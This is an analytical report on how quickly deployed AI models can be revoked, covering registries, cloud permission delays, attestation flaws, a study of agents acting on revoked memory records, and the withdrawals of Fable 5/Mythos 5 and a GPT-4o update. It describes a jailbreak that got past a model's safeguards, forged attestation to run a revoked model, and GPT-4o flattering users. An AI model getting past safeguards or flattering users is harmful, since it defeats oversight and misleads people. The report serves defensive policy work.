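According to Open Policy Agent's *Configuration*, the software waits 60 to 120 seconds before each new download by default. During the longest wait, the example fleet could answer 240,000 requests with a revoked model. A sample configuration from OSDU, a data platform for the energy industry, shortens the wait to between 6 and 12 seconds, which would reduce the maximum to 24,000 requests. If the waits averaged nine seconds, the 500 hosts would contact the registry about 56 times a second. Most of these contacts would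 transfer very little data, because the server can reply that nothing has changed. These figures are calculated from the settings and exclude the time needed to download and apply a bundle.

Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes a faster method called long polling. The host requests a new bundle, and the server delays its reply until the bundle changes or a time limit passes. The host then sends another request. Updates arrive almost as quickly as with pushed revocation, and the host keeps sending requests even if a reply is lost.

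If a new bundle fails its signature check, Open Policy Agent reports the error and keeps using the old one. An operator can also have it save bundles to disk, so that it can restart with the last saved bundle when the server is unreachable. Both choices make sense for ordinary access rules, but for revocation they amount to failing open, as with PayPal's gateway.

The signature check also does not use the time of signing, even if the signature includes it, so it would not stop a rollback to last week's bundle. An operator can fix this without changing the software by putting an expiry time in the bundle's data and adding a rule that refuses every model after that time. The bundle then works as a short-lived approval, provided the host's clock is right.

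### How long cloud permission changes take

Cloud providers also copy their customers' permissions to many servers, so a change takes time to reach them all. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that a policy change typically takes about two minutes, and possibly longer, while a change to a group's membership takes several minutes and potentially hours. Removing someone from a group is generally slower than adding them, although an approver needs removals to be faster. An operator can therefore usually withdraw a model faster by changing the policy directly than by removing people from a permitted group.

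Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns in *Troubleshoot IAM* that permission changes are not always visible immediately, because the system is eventually consistent: all copies of the data will agree in the end, but there is no deadline. AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* reports that changes in the service that manages encryption keys usually spread in less than a few seconds but can take several minutes. That delay would matter to an operator who revoked a model by disabling the key to its encrypted weights.

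During an AWS fault in December 2023, new and recently changed permissions were slow to take effect while existing ones worked normally, according to company notices reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023). In a fault like this, a model's revocation could be stuck, and neither its users nor an operator who monitors only whether requests succeed would notice. An operator could detect the problem by revoking a harmless test model every few minutes and measuring how long the last host takes to refuse it.

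### Restricting which models a cloud customer can use

A cloud customer can restrict models when they are deployed, when they are called, or both. Azure Policy, Microsoft's tool for enforcing a company's rules on its cloud resources, can block new deployments of models that are not on an approved list. On Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several developers, an administrator can deny permission to call a particular model.

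| Control | When it acts | Effect on an endpoint already running |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-model list in Azure Policy | At deployment | Reports that it breaks the rule but leaves it running |
| Permission rule for a model on Amazon Bedrock | On every call | Refuses new calls from the accounts the rule covers; other customers can still use the model |
| The customer's own gateway | On every call | Refuses calls that pass through the gateway; the endpoint stays up |
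| Deleting the endpoint | Once, when someone does it | Stops it, although another copy may be running elsewhere |

Suppose a company deploys an approved model on ten endpoints and later removes it from the approved list. If the list applies only at deployment, nobody can create another endpoint for the model, but the existing ten keep serving it until somebody deletes them. If the list applies to every call, the removal takes effect on all ten once it has spread through the provider's servers, and nobody has to find them.

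A rule on calls may still not cover an account that the administrator forgot to include. It also has no effect if the company runs the model's weights on ordinary rented machines, because requests then go straight to the company's own software and not through the provider's model service. The company would need a deployment rule to prevent new copies, a rule on calls to stop most use quickly, and a search for endpoints that neither rule covers.

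### When the attestation hardware has a flaw

In attestation, hardware signs a report of what a machine has loaded. The report is reliable only while the hardware is secure. If someone learns to forge reports, an operator could run a revoked model and present a report that names an approved one. The verifier, the service that decides whether to trust a report, then has to stop accepting reports from affected machines.

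When new firmware can fix a flaw, the chip's maker releases an update and publishes signed status data marking older versions as out of date. Each report includes the machine's firmware version, so the verifier can compare it with the status data. If an attacker has extracted a chip's signing key, an update may not be enough, and the maker has to revoke the certificate for that key, much as an issuer revokes a web certificate.

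The verifier may keep a copy of the status data until it expires, and this copy can go out of date just as an old copy of a model registry can. The verifier may also allow a grace period for operators to update their machines. If the status data lasted 30 days and the grace period were 14 days, a verifier could accept a flawed machine for up to 44 days after the maker published the change. Attackers would know about the flaw throughout this period, which would be longer if the flaw became public before the maker changed the status data, as it might if the maker wanted to give operators time to update first.

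A grace period can keep a whole fleet from stopping, which could happen if every affected machine were refused at once. If an operator updated 50 of its 500 hosts at a time and each batch took an hour, the work would take ten hours, plus time to test the new firmware. A regulator could allow that time for low-risk models but require updated hardware immediately for a model with serious hacking ability. Hosts would also have to attest again at regular intervals, so that none kept running on a report made before anyone found the flaw.

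### Revoked records in an AI agent's memory

Recording a revocation has no effect unless some part of the system acts on it. An experiment with AI agents demonstrates this, although it concerned revoked facts rather than revoked models. Many agents have a long-term memory of stored facts that they search when they need information. When a fact changes, some memory systems mark the old record as revoked but keep it for reference. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether agents still acted on such records.

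Each memory system held an old rule and the rule that replaced it. In one scenario, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one prohibited this. An agent received an ordinary question, searched the memory and chose between a safe action and an unsafe one. The test ran ten trials for each combination of nine scenarios, nine models and two memory systems (Graphiti and mem0), for a total of 1,620 trials per form of protection.

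| Protection | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| A check on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes revoked records from search results | 0 of 1,620 |

The instruction helped so little because the agent couldn't tell which rule was outdated. The memory system had marked the revoked rule, but it gave the agent only the text of the two rules. In every scenario, the revoked rule also appeared above its replacement in the search results. The check on the chosen action did better, but the researchers gave it the text of the revoked rules, which it would not have in normal use.

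Mem0 hides expired records by default, and the researchers turned that filter off for half of the trials, so the 43.1% figure does not show how often these products fail with their normal settings. Mem0's agents took 341 unsafe actions with the filter off and none in 810 trials with it on. Because nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the filter prevented the unsafe actions. It also means that mem0's default already worked when the record carried an expiry mark.

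Revocation also failed in ways that a filter could not fix. When the researchers supplied the change as ordinary text, mem0 and two other systems, langmem and cognee, stored both rules and recorded no revocation in any of the nine scenarios. A fifth system, Zep, recorded a revocation in six of the nine but did not show it to applications, so they could not filter out the revoked rule. The researchers wrote a program that guessed from the text which rule was outdated, but on Zep it only reduced unsafe actions from 364 to 315 in 810 trials.

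A model registry could fail in each of these ways. The approver's decision might never reach the registry, the registry's reply might list a model without its status, or the host might receive the status and ignore it. The percentages don't apply to registries, however, because an agent that reads two conflicting rules sometimes picks the right one, whereas a host that ignores a model's status will serve the revoked model every time. A host can also compare a digest and a status field exactly, without interpreting anything. The filter's perfect score is therefore good evidence for putting the check in ordinary software that every request must pass through, but it doesn't show whether the revocation would reach that software in time.

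In a further test, three agents shared one memory. The first did a task, the second separately worked out what the policy required, and the third planned related work. In 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent chose the unsafe action, the second did too, mostly because it found the same revoked rule. Filtering every agent's searches eliminated the unsafe actions. Similarly, a second gateway adds little protection against a revoked model if both gateways use the same out-of-date copy of the registry.

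Shen and colleagues also tested enforcing a revocation too late. They let a first agent act on the revoked rule, saved its decision in the memory, and only then turned on the filter for later agents. When they saved the decision directly as a new record, the later agents still acted unsafely in 72% to 83% of runs. The filter removed the revoked rule but not the decision based on it, which nobody had marked as revoked. When Graphiti selected what to save, it discarded most of these decisions, and the rate was between 7.5% and 12.8%.

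This result may apply directly to AI models. Before a revocation reaches a host, the revoked model may have written notes, code or instructions that an approved model will later use. Stopping the revoked model does not remove them. If every saved record included the digest of the model that wrote it, the operator could at least find those records and decide which to remove.

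## Withdrawals of AI models in service

Companies and governments have already withdrawn AI models that people were using. In the two urgent cases with published times, servers took between about five hours and a day to stop running the model. People took longer to decide to withdraw it, and in one case took nearly three weeks to reverse the withdrawal.

### Who can withdraw a model

A developer can withdraw a model from every service it controls, while a customer can only end its own use. The US government did so as a customer before the Fable 5 dispute. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing any lawful use of Anthropic's models, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models.

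Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many kinds of product. Under Article 93 of the Act, it may ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

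The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, and each term presumably has the same meaning for models. A withdrawal keeps a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, whereas a recall takes it out of service for those who already have it. A regulator that wanted 500 hosts to stop serving a model would need a recall.

The European Commission doesn't approve general-purpose AI models before release, so it has no approval to cancel. It must publish an up-to-date list of models with "systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties, but the list doesn't show which models may run. The EU AI Act sets no timetable for updating the list and doesn't require servers to check it. The Commission can request that a provider withdraw a model, perhaps after a formal dialogue, and the provider has to carry out the request.

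China has something closer to an allowlist. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the filed services, in batches. There were 302 at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, an average of about one addition every two days. An app built on a filed service must display the model's name and filing number.

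A user can look up that number, but a host can't compare it with the weights in its memory. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the violation, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. The rules don't require servers to check the published list before answering requests.

### Two proposals for a better record

McKernon and colleagues proposed a model registry in 2024 under which companies would face fines for using an unregistered model. To help companies check whether a model is registered, the government would run a searchable public database, give each model a unique identifier and issue developers with digital certificates similar to those used by websites.

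A company could probably meet this duty by looking the model up once, before signing a contract. Developers could limit their twice-yearly updates to their most capable models, so the entry for an older version might be out of date.

Saparning's 2026 design for deployment certificates is much better suited to automatic checks. An authority could suspend or revoke a certificate after a serious incident, a change to the system or the discovery of false evidence. Public logs and an API would report each suspension or revocation as it happened, rather than on a fixed schedule. However, Saparning sets no limit on how long a host may go without checking a certificate's status.

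Enforcement would rely mainly on insurance. A hospital that kept using a system that no longer had a certificate would lose its liability cover. This would give the hospital's managers a strong incentive to stop using the system, but the servers would keep running it until a manager acted.

The decision rule also needs work before a machine could apply it. Each deployment receives scores for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and passes if its lowest score reaches a threshold. But Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, so a program that followed the rule literally would reject a deployment for being too safe. He evidently intends a high score to mean low risk, since he says elsewhere that an authorisation lapses when the risk score falls too low.

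At present, then, a withdrawal order reaches a host as a letter to the company that runs it.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

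Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon notified Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday, 11 June. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* dates Jassy's warning to Friday, but Axios also reports that Amazon contacted the government on Thursday. At least five other companies also called officials.

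On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. According to an Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. Washington time they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing only a national security threat. Anthropic let the deadline pass. At 5:21 p.m., it received a written directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the directive's central demand, that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person". The directive didn't tell Anthropic to switch the models off. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. The directive therefore also covered foreign nationals in the United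 States, including those on Anthropic's staff.

American citizens in the United States could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic couldn't check nationality as requests came in, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had made a much narrower withdrawal. The government asked it to end one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic did so quickly, a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan. Mythos customers were organisations that Anthropic had admitted by name, so it could close a single account. But Fable 5 was open to the public, and its accounts didn't record the one fact the directive depended on.

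### When the models stopped

The best measurement comes from a customer, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. His script sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's API, the connection that other programs use. The model replied at 9:57:59 p.m. Washington time. The next attempt failed at 9:59:00 with an error message that Fable 5 was unavailable and a recommendation to use Opus 4.8.

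Willison lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Herrera and Nolan also put the shutdown at about 10 p.m., as does Axios. In 4 hours and 38 minutes, the example fleet of 500 hosts would answer 33 million requests.

Anthropic had announced the suspension well before then. According to IsDown (2026), which copies companies' status pages, the notice that Anthropic had suspended both models appeared at 00:50 UTC, or 8:50 p.m. in Washington. Willison could still use Fable 5 in the Claude app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, 11 minutes after the notice, and through the API at least 69 minutes after it. A regulator could not have relied on the notice as proof that the models had stopped.

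Amazon's cloud, AWS, had to revoke the models separately. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS says Anthropic has asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions. The notice is stamped 01:26 on 13 June, which is 9:26 p.m. on 12 June in Washington if the time is in UTC. It doesn't give the exact time AWS stopped serving the models, and the stop times on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry are also unknown.

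Other hosts may have stopped later, so Willison's figure is only a minimum. It is also a poor measure of how fast Anthropic's engineers worked, because it includes the time the company spent reading the directive and talking to officials. Anthropic posted its notice three and a half hours after the directive arrived, and Willison's access ended 69 minutes after that. If the engineers began work only when the notice went up, the technical delay for his account was about 69 minutes, but they may have started much earlier.

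Claude Marketplaces, a newsletter, reported that new sessions switched to the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while API calls to Fable 5 returned errors. Neither Anthropic's statements nor the press reports describe what happened to conversations or long agent tasks that were already running. Willison's test doesn't show this either, because each greeting was a new request.

Switching to another model keeps people working, but customers may get answers from a model they never approved, as can also happen with flagged requests. Returning an error is safer in this respect because customers then have to choose the replacement themselves.

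### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter didn't explain the security concern, so the government's reasons come mainly from officials who spoke to reporters. They said the jailbreak gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration first. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

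Anthropic replied on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over a narrow one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

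Anthropic's later tests supported part of this. It reported on 30 June that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But officials could still reasonably worry about the safeguards. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and it relied on safeguards to justify selling Fable 5 to the public. A technique that got past them once, even for a harmless purpose, was some evidence that another technique might get past them for a harmful purpose.

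Anthropic replied that it had set the safeguards to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the technique had only unblocked requests within that margin. Thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. These are good arguments, but most of the tests are Anthropic's own and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the jailbreak was.

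### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular product. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. One rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the directive applied to foreign nationals from every country.

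It is also unclear whether a foreigner who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. A deemed export requires the provider to release technology, but users of Fable 5 never see its weights or source code, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could answer that users might copy the model's abilities by training another model on its replies, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has often warned about. But the same rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to source code.

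A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar case against the directive. Members of Congress also had questions about the directive, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) calls a significant new use of export powers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

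Anthropic complied with the order before arguing against it. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it refused, and a company with less to lose might have kept serving the models while its lawyers contested the order. A regulator that wants a model to stop within minutes therefore needs a legal power that operators already recognise, or disputes over that power will delay the shutdown.

### Restoring access

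The first users regained access after two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to his letter, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes his finding that safeguards were adequate for "certain trusted partners". Anthropic could enforce the annex's allowlist of organisations, but could not enforce a rule about nationality in the same way.

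The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. The company promised to restore it on the three outside clouds "as quickly as possible" but gave no dates. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* (2026) lists the suspension as a 19-day incident, Anthropic's longest in a year.

Once the government had decided, the technical work of restoring the service took about a day. The previous 18 days had gone partly on deliberation and partly on a new classifier, which Anthropic trained and government researchers tested. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. A customer whose approval specified the safeguards of 9 June would have had to approve Fable 5 again.

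Anthropic has since proposed that the industry agree on how to rate a jailbreak, which might make the next decision faster. Its draft scale has four criteria: how much the technique adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others can find the technique. For the worst jailbreaks, Anthropic would start countermeasures as soon as it confirmed their severity. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. The draft doesn't set a score at which a model should be taken offline, the point on which the company and the government disagreed.

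### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, without any government order, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April, was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off.

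By Sunday, 27 April, complaints had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company made the change gradually to keep the service stable.

The decision therefore took two or three days, and the rollback took another day. If OpenAI moved users back at an even rate, half of that day's answers still came from the withdrawn version, which would be 86 million answers for the example fleet. A slow rollback is sensible when the fault is flattery, but a dangerous model would need to be withdrawn faster.

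OpenAI's service never stopped for most users. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI could change the system prompt at once, without replacing any weights, and had an earlier version that users already accepted.

The name "GPT-4o" stayed the same through the update and the rollback, so a gateway that checked only the model's name would not have detected either change. To withdraw only the bad version, a registry would have needed a separate entry for each update.

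### Scheduled retirements

Most withdrawals are routine. Developers retire old models to free up chips for new ones, and usually announce the date in advance. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) discusses a census of 22 retirements at three providers. The models had lasted between 4 and 40 months, with a median of about 16 and a mean of nearly 19. At that mean lifetime, a company whose gateway offers 100 models would lose about five a month. This is a rough estimate because the sample is small and may be incomplete.

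A model retired from one service may keep running on another. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from its own services on 19 February 2026, while Google Cloud kept both available for longer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice, but said that nothing would change in the API for the time being, so companies could still build the model into their own products.

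A registry entry that marks a model only as "retired" would be wrong for some hosts, so it needs to name the service as well as the model. Hosts also need to refresh the entry, because retirement dates can change. In April 2026, Google gave 16 October as the retirement date for two of its Gemini 2.5 models, but its schedule later listed 20 October.

Retirements are the easiest withdrawals to enforce because the registry can put the date in the approval record months ahead. Each host can then use its own clock to stop serving the model on that date, even if it has lost contact with the registry. The earlier formula for the best sync interval should exclude retirements because it concerns revocations that hosts can't foresee.

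### Comparing the delays

| Withdrawal | Time to decide | Technical delay | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | About a day from Amazon's warning to the directive | Unknown; one customer lost access 4 hours 38 minutes after the directive | 14 days for some Mythos 5 customers, 19 for Fable 5 |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Two or three days after release | About 24 hours | None; the earlier version took over |
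| Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5, February 2026 | Unknown; scheduled in advance | None on Anthropic's services if they stopped on the date; Google Cloud stopped later | No return planned |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Unknown; 15 days' notice | None if it stopped on the date; the API continued | No return planned |

In both urgent cases, a faster connection between the registry and hosts would have saved hours at most, while an earlier decision could have saved a day or more. Per-request checks would have been more valuable if the approver could have decided in minutes, as it might after a developer discovers that attackers are already using a model.

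One suspension can't establish how long the next will take. If the two delays came from the same process, the second would have a 50% chance of being longer than the first. By a standard statistical rule, a regulator would need to observe 59 withdrawals to be 95% confident that at least 95% of all withdrawals finish within the longest time seen. An operator could collect that many measurements in a day by running the test revocations suggested earlier, rather than waiting for real emergencies.

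Such drills would measure the technical delay, but they would show little about how fast officials decide and nothing about an operator who refuses to obey. Once they had decided to act, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted their models to stop, so neither case tests the defences against a dishonest host.

### What takes over from a withdrawn model

After a model is withdrawn, another usually has to replace it, and the replacement may behave differently. Ku and Siddiqui reanalysed an experiment in which several models each answered "approve" or "decline" three times on the same 50 cases. The hosting company Groq had recommended GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B. When each case was decided by the majority of a model's three answers, Llama 3.3 70B approved 23 cases and GPT-OSS 120B approved 6. Their decisions differed on 19 of the 50 cases.

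Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a model rarely changed its own decision when it saw the same case again. But the newer model had a longer answer limit and a reasoning setting that the older one lacked, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that a recommended substitute will make the same decisions. Hosts can switch safely only if somebody has tested and approved the substitute before the emergency.

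Investigators may also need to run the withdrawn model. Suppose a bank's model refused a loan and a court wants to know whether it would have approved the same applicant with a different postcode. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and, generally, automatic logs for at least six months. Ku and Siddiqui point out that neither duty guarantees that anyone can still run the model. The records might show what the model decided, but to answer the court's question, someone would have to run the original weights on the application with the postcode changed.

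After withdrawing a model everywhere else, a registry could still approve it for named investigators on one isolated host. That approval should expire within days unless the investigators renew it, so that nobody can quietly turn the host back into a public service.
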